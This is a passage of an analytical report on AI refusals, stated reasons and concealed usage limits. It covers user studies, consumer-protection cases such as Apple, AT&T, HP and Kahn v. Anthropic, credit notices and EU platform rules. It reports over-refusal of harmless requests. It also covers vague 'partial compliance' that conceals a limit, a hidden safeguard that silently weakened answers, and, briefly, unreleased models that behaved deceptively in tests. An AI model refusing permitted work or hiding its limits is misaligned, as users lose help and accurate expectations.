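Adding a reason to a refusal raised satisfaction by 0.77 points and perceived transparency by 1.53. The gains might have been larger with more dangerous requests. The questions included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", which are hard to justify refusing.

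The result for vague answers is more troubling. Zheng and colleagues use "partial compliance" for deliberately vague or incomplete answers that don't say the chatbot is refusing anything. Participants rated these slightly *more* transparent than refusals with an explanation. The vague answers disclosed nothing about the chatbot's decision, so the rating can't reflect how much it disclosed about that decision. People also gave higher transparency ratings when an answer matched their expectations, so the rating probably measures their satisfaction with the answer as much as the information it gave them.

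Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance because it can give general information without the dangerous details. That may be reasonable for safety, but Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5 also gave people a weaker answer without telling them. Participants rated each answer immediately, so the experiment measured how people respond to a concealed limit they haven't discovered. Researchers who had used Fable reacted very differently once they knew about the safeguard.

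### Ethical and technical refusals

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch labeled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest with 88% accuracy. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons. Technical refusals, in which the model lacked an ability or information, won 16%, and ethical refusals won 8%. After adjusting for the models, the length of the answers and other features, Pasch estimated that a technical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 21 percentage points and an ethical refusal by 37.

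People may well forgive "I can't" more readily than "I shouldn't". An ethical refusal can imply that something is wrong with the person asking, and Li and colleagues found that models mostly word their refusals of harmful prompts in ethical terms. But Pasch's figures don't prove that the stated reason makes the difference, because the two kinds of refusal follow different requests. If someone asks for today's gold price and one model admits that it has no current data, a suspicious user has reason to prefer that refusal to another model's confident answer, which may be invented. If one model refuses to tell a joke and another tells it, the user has no such reason to prefer the refusal.

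Pasch's categories also mix the kind of reason with whether the model gave one. One example of an ethical refusal is a bare apology in response to a question about hacking, so Pasch could classify it only from the question. The example of a technical refusal names its cause, a lack of real-time data. Part of the gap between the two categories could therefore come from whether the refusal was explained. This would fit Pasch's finding that longer ethical refusals won more often (by 9 points for each standard deviation of length), while length made no significant difference to technical ones. Pasch counted responses that gave both kinds of reason as ethical, so the data can't show how people react to mixed reasons.

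Ethical refusals won more often when an automated filter had flagged the prompt as sensitive (11%) than when it hadn't (7%). About 70% of ethical refusals were responses to unflagged prompts, including harmless jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

Companies that use AI models to grade answers could underestimate users' dissatisfaction with ethical refusals. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favorably than people did, but found no such difference for technical refusals.

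Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs from 15 models to compare how often people sent another message after a refusal and after an answer to a nearly identical prompt. This comparison is possible because a model's output is partly random, so it may refuse one person's request and answer another's. In seven of the 13 estimates precise enough to use, a refusal reduced the share of people who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

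For one model, Koala-13b, people who met a refusal were 21 points less likely to continue, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev adjusted for the content of the prompts. The gap that Pasch found between ethical and technical refusals might also shrink with this adjustment.

Kireyev also found that short refusals by one version of GPT-4 made users 16.6 points less likely to continue the conversation, and long ones 9.6 points. Long refusals probably contain more reasons, but they may also be more polite or offer more help, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of explanations alone. Continuing a conversation also doesn't show that a user's trust is accurate. Users may sensibly leave because they understand that a rule forbids the request, or keep trying because they have misunderstood. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of messages sent after a refusal repeated the request or pushed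 it further.

### Comforting reasons in mental health conversations

Some users prefer a reason that may mislead them. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of the 53. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated the effects of refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07. The sample is small and the study didn't compare randomly assigned wordings, so it can't show how much a particular reason helps, but people's descriptions of their reactions are useful.

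Users liked refusals that cited the system's limits. One praised Replika, a companion app, for the message "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." That is kinder than telling a distressed person that they have said something inappropriate. But if the company has decided the app should not discuss the topic, the message makes a safety rule look like a technical gap, and the user may try again later, expecting the app to have improved.

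The same woman preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject because "they're easy to identify". She had come to see the changes of subject as camouflage that made it harder to understand what was going on.

Another user mentioned that alcohol made him more tired than it had when he was young, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He felt it was no longer on his side and began to worry about what would happen to his information. The reason lowered his trust, and the drop was partly warranted because the reply showed him that the system had misread an ordinary remark. But the reply gave him no evidence about his privacy.

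### Empty explanations

A reason can persuade people even if it contains no information. In 1978, the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask people at a photocopier for permission to go first. When the person wanted to make five copies, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% agreed if the person was in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. When the person wanted to make 20 copies, 24% agreed with either the empty reason or no reason, compared with 42% for the rush.

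In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues ran a similar test with software, using a prototype that recommended food. They found that empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. With only 30 people split into three groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The reasons in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues also contained almost no information. The researchers assigned "insufficient information" and "conflicting information" to the questions, so neither reason described anything the system had done. Both worked equally well. When refusals were rare, the reasons raised satisfaction by more than half a point, though they couldn't have helped anyone predict the system's behavior.

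As in the photocopier study, the reasons Nahar and colleagues tested helped with a small nuisance but did little for a larger one. In the photocopier study, however, a real reason still helped with the larger request. A specific and true reason might likewise help people accept frequent refusals, but Nahar and colleagues didn't test one.

Giving users more detailed reasons doesn't necessarily make their trust more accurate. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that people who saw an AI's reasoning trusted it more but made less use of what only they knew. A model had rewritten that reasoning from a much longer original into a short first-person story supporting the decision. If the story persuades someone to set aside a relevant fact, their trust has increased but become less accurate.

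### How much explanation is enough?

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) tested three amounts of explanation in an online course where students graded one another's essays and an algorithm helped to determine the final grade. According to WARC, a marketing information service, 103 students took part. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less if they received little explanation. If they also learned how the procedure worked, their disappointment no longer affected their trust. But when Kizilcec added more information about the outcome, they again trusted the system less. Students who got the grade they expected trusted it about equally with any amount of explanation.

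Like the disappointed students, people who run into a limit on an AI product usually expected more than they got. This suggests that a short explanation of how the limit works could matter most to them, and that other users would barely notice the explanation.

Kizilcec concludes that designers should provide neither too little nor too much information. That is good advice for raising trust, but it doesn't address whether students should have trusted their grades. If the extra information revealed that the grading was unreliable, the students who lost trust had understood it correctly. A company therefore can't use this result to argue that leaving out details is good for its users.

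### What happened after explanations on Reddit

On Reddit, researchers could see both what people thought of an explanation and what they did afterwards. Moderators remove posts that break a community's rules, but only sometimes explain why. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) studied 32 million posts and found that people who received explanations were less likely to have another post removed later. People often learned the community's norms from these explanations.

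This is some of the best evidence that reasons can make expectations more accurate, because a person who avoids a second removal has probably learned what is allowed. It isn't conclusive, because moderators decide which removals to explain and may make more effort with people who seem willing to learn. Someone could also use an explanation to get around a rule without respecting its purpose, which is the risk AI companies cite when they keep the details of their safety checks private.

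The companion survey *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) questioned 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. About 37% didn't understand why, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation or read the community's guidelines were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. This is also a correlation, and people who read guidelines may be more cooperative to begin with.

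*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) found that an explanation given to someone who broke a rule also changed the behavior of others who saw it. An AI assistant usually explains a refusal in a private conversation, so other users learn nothing from it unless the company also publishes the rule.

The effect probably depends on the details. *Who, Why, and How*, a study of 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, examined how later behavior varied with who moderated a post, which kind of rule it broke and how the message was worded. Reddit's moderators are mostly volunteers and seldom gain financially from removing a post, but an AI company may save money by limiting an answer, so its users have more reason to doubt the explanation.

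### The missing experiment on technical, safety and commercial reasons

A brief search found no experiment that varies only whether the stated reason for the same limit on an AI product is technical, safety or commercial. The nearest studies each cover part of the question. Nahar and colleagues randomly assigned people a technical reason or none, and the reason raised satisfaction with rare refusals by 17% of the scale's range. Zheng and colleagues did the same with requests that raise safety concerns, and the gain was 13%. The tasks and answers in the two studies differed too much to show which kind of reason people accept more easily. Pasch compared the two kinds directly, but without random assignment.

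None of these studies tested a commercial reason. Research on how people judge motives suggests that users would dislike one, particularly if it sounded greedy. It could still make their trust more accurate, because they would learn that paying will help and that waiting or rewording won't. If a study measured only satisfaction, the most useful explanation might therefore score lowest.

A better experiment would ask people to predict what happens next and then score their predictions. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the probability someone gives and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose a feature is available only on a more expensive plan, so waiting an hour won't make it work. A user with no explanation might give waiting a 50% chance of success, which scores 0.25. One who learns the commercial reason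 might say 5% and score 0.0025. One who reads that the servers are busy might say 90% and score 0.81, much worse than the user with no explanation.

These numbers are invented, but researchers could collect real ones by giving some participants the true reason, some a false one and some none. They could then tell participants the truth and show them a second limit with a new explanation. That would measure how much a company's false reason reduces people's belief in a true one later.

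## What have regulators done when firms concealed limits on their products?

Regulators have mostly punished firms for not disclosing a limit, and have usually let the limit continue once customers knew about it. Apple, AT&T and HP each paid millions after slowing or blocking a product without properly telling buyers. Apple paid even though it had a good technical reason for its limit. In November 2026 a US judge used similar reasoning in a case about how Anthropic advertises Claude's usage limits.

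### Deception by omission

A firm can deceive customers by leaving out a fact that would have changed their decision. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and published its test for deception in 1983. As the FTC (2016) restated that test, an omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect what they do or decide about the product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the firm meant to mislead anyone.

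Silence alone isn't always deceptive. In its 1983 statement, the FTC wrote that it can sometimes presume that an omission misleads people, but in other cases it needs evidence. A year later, it distinguished half-truths from pure silence in a case about International Harvester, whose tractors could spurt hot fuel at the driver. The company had known of the danger and hadn't warned farmers adequately. The FTC found this unfair but not deceptive, because the company hadn't said anything that was misleading without the warning. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

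The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) has separate articles on misleading actions and misleading omissions. An omission is misleading if the average consumer needs the missing information to make an informed decision and would probably have decided differently with it. Hiding the information, or giving it unclearly or too late, also counts as an omission. The preamble extends the ban to practices that occur after the customer has signed a contract, so the rules can protect subscribers deciding whether to stay as well as people deciding whether to join.

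### Apple's slowed iPhones

In 2016, some iPhones were shutting down without warning because their worn batteries couldn't always supply the brief bursts of power the processor needed. In January 2017, Apple released iOS 10.2.1, an update that slowed the processor at such moments. It extended the measure to the iPhone 7 that December. Apple reported that shutdowns had fallen sharply, but it didn't tell owners that their phones might run slower.

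iPhone owners discovered the slowdown themselves. In December 2017 one of them wrote on Reddit that an old iPhone had sped up after a battery change. John Poole, whose company makes the speed test Geekbench, then showed that many iPhones' scores clustered at several lower levels after Apple's software updates. Many people took this as proof of planned obsolescence, making a product wear out early so that customers replace it. Apple denied that it had ever degraded a product to sell upgrades, apologized for how it had communicated, and cut the price of a new battery from $79 to $29. In 2018 it added a display of the battery's condition and a way to turn off the slowdown.

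Apple's technical reason is credible, because a new battery restored the phone's speed. But Apple could still profit from the secrecy, because someone who didn't know that a $79 battery would solve the problem might buy a new phone for ten times as much. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, gave some evidence of this in January 2019, when he listed cheap battery replacements among the reasons for disappointing iPhone sales. If customers buy fewer phones once they know that a new battery solves the problem, then Apple withheld a material fact.

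In France, a campaign group against planned obsolescence filed a complaint about Apple, and the Paris prosecutor asked the consumer protection agency, the DGCCRF, to investigate. Planned obsolescence has been a crime in France since 2015, but the case ended with a penalty for a misleading commercial practice by omission. Apple hadn't told owners that software updates could slow their phones, and owners couldn't return to the earlier software. In February 2020 Apple agreed to pay €25 million, and it had to publish a statement about the penalty on its website for a month.

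In November 2020 Apple agreed to pay another $113 million to 33 US states and the District of Columbia, without admitting wrongdoing. The states alleged that it had concealed the battery problem and profited when people replaced their phones. The settlement requires Apple to give truthful information about battery health, performance and power management on its website, in update notes and on the iPhone itself.

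### AT&T's "unlimited" data

AT&T sold unlimited data plans to smartphone owners until 2010 and then let existing customers keep them. In 2011 it began to slow these customers' connections once they used a certain amount of data in a month, in some cases as little as two gigabytes. In an October 2014 complaint, the FTC alleged that AT&T had done this to at least 3.5 million people, more than 25 million times, and that speeds often fell by 80% to 90%. Customers who cancelled their contracts in response had to pay termination fees, typically hundreds of dollars.

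AT&T's stated reason was technical, since heavy users can congest a mobile network. But the design of the limit makes a mix of technical and commercial reasons most likely. AT&T slowed people for the rest of the month even when the network wasn't busy, and it didn't slow customers on metered plans, who paid extra when they used more. Plus subscribers can similarly get around OpenAI's five-hour cap by buying credits.

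AT&T argued that it had been completely open. It had put notices on bills, issued a press release that led to nearly 2,000 news stories, and texted customers before slowing their data for the first time. It also said the policy affected only about 3% of its customers. The FTC based its case on what AT&T had promised. People in AT&T's own focus groups had objected that "unlimited should mean unlimited". The FTC charged AT&T with deception, for not adequately disclosing the slowdown to people it had promised unlimited data, and with unfairness, for changing the service of customers already under contract.

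AT&T spent years arguing that the FTC had no authority over it, because phone companies are exempt from parts of the law as "common carriers". A federal appeals court rejected this in 2018, and the two sides settled in November 2019. AT&T paid $60 million toward partial refunds, about $17 for each of the 3.5 million people. Under the settlement, it may not describe the speed or amount of its data, for example as "unlimited", without prominently disclosing any material restriction. The disclosure can't be in fine print or available only through a link.

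### HP's blocked cartridges

HP sells many printers cheaply and earns much of its profit from ink. Its "dynamic security" system checks the chip on a cartridge and can block cartridges with another maker's chip. Software updates can extend the block to cartridges that used to work. In September 2016, many owners' cartridges stopped working this way, and some owners reported a message that the cartridge was missing or damaged. Two weeks later, HP apologized for its poor communication and offered an update that removed the block from the affected printers.

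HP has said that the system protects print quality, HP's intellectual property and, more recently, customers' security. The security reason has some basis, because a researcher in an HP-sponsored program showed that a cartridge's chip could be used to attack a printer. But HP's chief executive, Enrique Lores, also gave a commercial reason in a 2024 television interview, when he called a customer who doesn't buy HP's supplies "a bad investment".

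Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, fined two HP companies a total of €10 million in December 2020 for two practices and prohibited HP from continuing them. HP hadn't properly told buyers that its printers would accept only cartridges with HP chips. It had also used the printers' software to record which cartridges people used, without their knowledge. According to the authority, HP used these records to plan its commercial strategy and to refuse help under the legal guarantee to people who had used other makers' ink. HP's printer listings now include a notice that the device is meant for cartridges with an HP chip and that updates may block cartridges that currently work.

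### Was the offence the limit, the silence or a false reason?

All three cases centered on the firms' failure to tell customers about the limits. After the settlements, Apple could still slow phones with worn batteries and AT&T could still slow heavy users' data, as long as customers knew. The Italian authority objected to HP's concealment and its use of the data, but didn't order HP to accept every cartridge. Only the FTC's unfairness charge against AT&T challenged the limit itself, because customers had signed contracts for better service and had to pay to leave.

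Regulators did not have to prove that any of the three firms had lied about its reason for the limit in order to penalise it. Apple's explanation was probably true, AT&T's was at least partly true, and HP had several reasons that could all be true. Giving a false reason can still be a separate offence. If a printer displays a message that a working cartridge is damaged, its owner may throw the cartridge away and buy another.

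Apple had a good technical reason for its limit but was still penalized. The tests for deception concern what customers understood and decided, so a reason they never heard can't help the firm much. Apple's reason may have spared it a worse outcome, however, because the French case began with an accusation of planned obsolescence and ended with a penalty for an omission. A technical reason matters more when the charge is unfairness, because the FTC then has to weigh the benefits of the practice. AT&T could have argued that slowing a few people kept the network usable for everyone else, but it settled, as Apple did, so no court decided how much weight that argument deserved.

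The European Union has since made its rules more specific. A 2024 amendment, due to apply from September 27, 2026, bans firms from withholding the fact that a software update will make a device or digital service work worse, or that a product will work less well with other makers' supplies. These provisions seem to describe the Apple and HP cases. The ban on withholding information about updates could also cover an update to an AI app, although a smaller usage allowance probably isn't a software update.

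### The ruling on Claude's usage limits

The closest AI equivalent of the AT&T case is *Kahn v. Anthropic*, which Claude subscriber Karl Kahn filed in federal court in California in June 2026. Anthropic advertised its two Max plans as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than the Pro plan. Those multiples apply to each five-hour session. All three plans also have weekly limits, and the Max plans' weekly limits are not five or 20 times the Pro plan's.

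The *Kahn v Anthropic PBC Complaint* (2026) bases its figures on emails that Anthropic sent in July 2025, when it announced the weekly limits. Each subscriber received only the email about their own plan, so nobody could compare the plans without seeing other people's emails. The table uses Anthropic's lower estimates for its model Sonnet 4.

| Plan | Price per month | Hours per week | Multiple of Pro | Monthly price for each weekly hour |
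|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 40 | 1 | $0.50 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 140 | 3.5 | $0.71 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 240 | 6 | $0.83 |

Anthropic offered the largest plan with the words "Save 50%". That is correct for a single session, because the subscriber gets four times as much usage as on Max 5x for twice the price. Over a whole week, by these estimates, each hour costs about 17% more than on Max 5x. Kahn found that one fully used session consumed 15% of his weekly allowance, so fewer than seven such sessions would use it up.

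Anthropic has a reasonable reply. The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage* pointed out that the weekly limits were not secret, and someone who works in short, intense bursts may get 20 times as much from the plan. Anthropic argued that its terms clearly referred to extra use per session, according to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026). It also told the court that it had never promised fixed usage rates, according to the title of Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

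Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was not convinced. In his *Order on Motion to Dismiss* of November 6, 2026, he reasoned that customers pay by the month, so they could plausibly expect five or 20 times as much usage per month. The sales page had an asterisk after "more usage", but the explanation that the multiples apply per session was "two hyperlinks away". AT&T's settlement prohibits the same kind of disclosure.

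The ruling doesn't establish that Anthropic misled anyone, because at this stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Courts in California rarely dismiss such claims early. The case is still only a proposed class action. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* that Kahn and a second plaintiff, Solomon Smith, can proceed with claims of negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract. Tse dismissed their claims under two state laws on unfair competition and false advertising, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

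A third state law protects only people who buy something for personal use. Smith's claim under that law survived, but Tse dismissed Kahn's because Kahn hadn't given enough detail to show that he used Claude for himself rather than for business. Programmers who use AI subscriptions for work are often the first to notice a weaker model or a smaller cap, and they may have the least protection under consumer law.

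In September, *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* (Tate, 2026) reported a new class action that also accuses Anthropic of misleading advertising about usage on its top plan.

### Silent model changes, smaller caps and flexible terms

The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5 would probably have been the easiest of the recent silent changes to attack as deceptive. Anthropic's launch post promised notices for the other safeguards and left this one out, which looks more like a half-truth than silence. Anthropic could point to its disclosure in the system card, but a passage in a long technical document is hardly more prominent than a page two links away.

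Materiality would be harder to establish. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect very few requests, so most customers would have subscribed anyway. However, the test that Tse applied also allows a court to consider the consumers the advertising targeted, and AI researchers might well have chosen another tool. Many of them would then face Kahn's problem, because they use Claude for work.

An accidental decline is different from a deliberate one, at least until the company finds the bug. After that, selling the product without a warning is harder to defend. The FTC also treats every sale as an implied claim that the product is fit for its purpose, and failing to perform services promised in a contract can be deceptive. A coding assistant that does slightly worse on a benchmark is probably still fit for its purpose, but one that loses track of what it was doing in the middle of a task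 might not be.

The AT&T case suggests that cutting a current customer's allowance could be unfair even if the company announces it. In the ruling on Claude, however, Tse rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening usage limits during billing periods. The two cases are consistent if fairness depends on the cost of leaving. AT&T's customers faced a fee of hundreds of dollars, while someone who pays for Claude by the month is left with a weaker service for a few weeks at most. A subscriber who has paid for a year in advance is closer to AT&T's customers.

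The timing of a disclosure matters too. Subscribers who had renewed just before Elon Musk explained Grok Bot's smaller allowance got the information too late for it to affect their decision. An announcement before the next payment would have let them reconsider.

AI companies usually reserve the right to change what they sell. The disclaimer on Anthropic's sales page, as quoted in Kahn's complaint, made prices and plans "subject to change at Anthropic's discretion", and an older version of Anthropic's terms allowed the company to revise them "in our sole discretion". Such a clause may defeat a claim that the company broke its contract. It is a weaker defence against a charge of deception, because warning customers that something might change doesn't inform them that it has. Separate EU rules on digital services require the contract to give a valid reason for such changes.

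### The FTC's 2026 inquiries and other lawsuits

The FTC has begun to investigate AI companies under the same law it used against AT&T, but mainly over safety. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on September 30, 2026 that an investigation begun earlier that year covered the two companies and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Two weeks later the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long. A civil investigative demand is a kind of subpoena that the FTC uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit.

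*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. It has authority over how companies charge for their services and whether they have misled users, so it could investigate usage caps or hidden restrictions. None of the reports suggests that it has done so.

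On October 26 the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, without naming them. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The demands are not accusations, and the agency has not publicly alleged that Anthropic broke the law.

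A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the same day that the FTC sent its demands. They allege that OpenAI misled users, including children, about how safe ChatGPT is. Their complaint is in a sense the opposite of Kahn's, because it concerns protection that the company allegedly promised but didn't provide. A company facing such a lawsuit has reason to add more safety limits and to describe them accurately.

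In another lawsuit, ChatGPT users alleged that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud for computing power. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the case to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. If the allegation is true, some of what looked to users like a technical shortage had a commercial cause, in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI that users had never seen.

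## What happens when the law requires a stated reason?

When a law requires firms to give reasons, they usually do, but the reasons are often too general to be very useful. Companies have filed billions of explanations under the European Union's rules for online platforms, and more than two-thirds of those in one large sample relied on stock text. US credit law prohibits the vaguest reasons, but outsiders can't easily check how many of the others are true. No major law in either place clearly requires an AI company to explain a refusal or a usage cap to the affected user. The closest is an EU rule on digital services, which covers some changes to paid subscriptions.

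### Credit refusals in the United States

A US lender that turns down a complete application has 30 days to notify the applicant. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the notice must give specific reasons or tell applicants they can ask for them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the details of the notice.

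America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes Regulation B, under which a lender can't simply cite its "internal standards or policies" or say that the applicant's credit score was too low. An AI assistant that cited only its "guidelines" when declining a request would not meet that standard.

The reasons also have to be true. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency in charge of the regulation, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system counts the age of someone's car against them, the lender must disclose that factor even if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted. For example, it can just state "length of residence" and leave applicants to work out that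 they moved too recently.

Some lenders score applicants first and then have a person review them. The reasons these lenders give for a rejection must come from the stage that the applicant failed. AI products also handle requests in stages, and the model often can't tell that a separate filter has blocked something. Under a similar rule, the explanation would have to come from the filter.

Even an honest lender may have a choice of true reasons to give. The CFPB accepts several methods for picking the principal ones. For example, a lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, using the average for either applicants who only just passed or all applicants.

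| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 5 | 35 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 20 | 10 | 19 | 9 |
| Payment history | 25 | 27 | 2 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 55 | 72 | 17 | 84 | 29 |

The main reason is length of residence under the first comparison and income under the second. In practice the lender would probably list both, since the CFPB considers up to four reasons helpful. The choice is harder with a machine-learning model, because the effect of one factor can depend on all the others. There are no separate points to compare, so the lender has to estimate how much each factor contributed, and different methods can produce different answers.

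In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that a lender can't use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific reasons for its decisions. The agency's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) concerned its sample form, which has a checklist of common reasons. A lender using AI may not tick the nearest box if it doesn't reflect the real reason. Nor may it describe the reason so broadly that the real one is obscured, as Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) explained. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to be more specific than "purchasing history".

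The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It decided not to enforce or rely on them during a review, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, and left open whether it would reinstate some.

The duty still stands, because it comes from the act and the regulation. The website CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, last checked in August 2026, still includes the sample forms and the rule that their "proper use" satisfies the duty to give reasons. A lender could now more easily argue that ticking the closest box is proper use. That argument looks weak given the requirement to describe the actual factors accurately, but the agency is less likely to contest it. Applicants can still sue for their losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages. It is hard to know how often lenders give false reasons,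 because the notices go to individual applicants and no public database collects them.

### Statements of reasons on online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) created such a database for a different kind of decision. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. If a hosting service restricts a user's content or account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The duty covers posts that a platform demotes as well as those it removes, so on paper it bans most shadowbanning. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, summarizes what the statement must contain:

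- the restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts and in which countries it applies
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- whether the company used automated tools
- the law or contract term it relied on, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can challenge the decision.

Online platforms must also send a copy of each stated reason, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Researchers can therefore check millions of these reasons at once, which they can't do for credit decisions.

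*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analyzed about 131 million early statements. Companies based 99.8% of them on their own terms and only 0.2% on the law. A platform's terms can be quite precise, but the explanations often weren't. Google Shopping used one standard text for the facts of the case in 99.5% of its statements, and TikTok used one in 98.5%. Together, the two companies filed 69% of the statements about broken terms. Facebook cited the same section of its terms every time and used only two descriptions of the facts, one for accounts and one for content. The one for content read "This content was determined to violate terms of use", which restates the decision without explaining it.

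The volume of decisions doesn't fully excuse this. AliExpress also automated most of its decisions, yet it gave specific explanations for about 173,000 items it had classed as illegal. In one of its statements, it told a seller that a product resembled another company's logo closely enough to confuse buyers. (Most of these explanations were in Chinese, which may have limited their value to European customers.)

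In the same data, platforms labeled only 0.08% of their visibility restrictions as demotions. They put 8% under "other", and nearly nine-tenths of those were videos barred from TikTok's recommendation feed or items with "limited distribution". By that count, platforms filed roughly 90 times as many demotions under "other" as under the proper label, so someone who searched the database for shadowbanning by its official name would miss almost all of it.

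Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, studied 353 million statements from eight social media platforms. On five of the eight, the most common category was "scope of platform service", a mixed group that includes nudity, age limits and banned goods. Platforms rarely used the optional fields for more detail. About 83% of YouTube's statements had a keyword, and the keyword was always "other".

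### Vague forms and false entries

The form itself may be partly responsible. It offers 17 categories, of which 14 name a kind of harm or illegal content and three are catch-alls. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that one catch-all, for other violations of a provider's terms, lists nudity and age restrictions among its examples, although these overlap with categories such as the protection of minors. A company can then choose between two true answers, and the vaguer one is safer. Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model sort the platforms' terms into the categories. It chose this catch-all more than any other category, but it agreed poorly with a human reader, so the overlap in the form is the better evidence. (They also treat the 99.8% figure as the share of statements in the catch-all category. It is really the share that cite a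 company's terms, which is a separate field.)

The form has no category for rules that protect a business, such as conditions for selling or advertising on the site. Ranucci and colleagues propose a compulsory field for the type of rule, such as harm-based, commercial, procedural or eligibility-based. AI products also leave out a similar distinction, between safety and commercial reasons.

Some entries are probably false. X reported that it had used no automation and had acted on every item the day it appeared, which Trujillo and his coauthors found implausible. The Commission later standardized the separate transparency reports that platforms publish, which made them easier to compare with the entries. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two for 630 million statements from the second half of 2025.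 The table shows how many times each platform acted on its own initiative against content that broke its terms.

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 million | 4.0 million |
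| X | None | 20.9 million |

The differences don't show which figure is wrong, and some could come from different ways of counting. All eight platforms in the study had substantial inconsistencies more than two years after the database opened.

An automatic check of the form can't solve this. Brandes made three artificial decision records and introduced 164 defects into them, one at a time. The basic check rejected every record with a missing compulsory field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the rule, the limits and the route for a challenge were blank. More elaborate checks caught more of the defects, but a false record passed all of them. Brandes also looked at 25 real statements from 25 platforms, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. A language model coded this small sample, and Brandes checked it.

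Vague reasons also weaken the right to challenge a decision. The German civil rights group GFF argued in a complaint about YouTube that users can hardly contest a decision without knowing why it was made or which part of a post broke the rules.

### Does Article 17 apply to AI assistants?

Article 17 probably doesn't cover an ordinary refusal by an AI assistant. The European Commission brought ChatGPT under the strictest part of the DSA on August 31, 2026, but as a very large online search engine. The extra duties apply by January 2027 and mainly concern risks to society, such as harm to minors or elections, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

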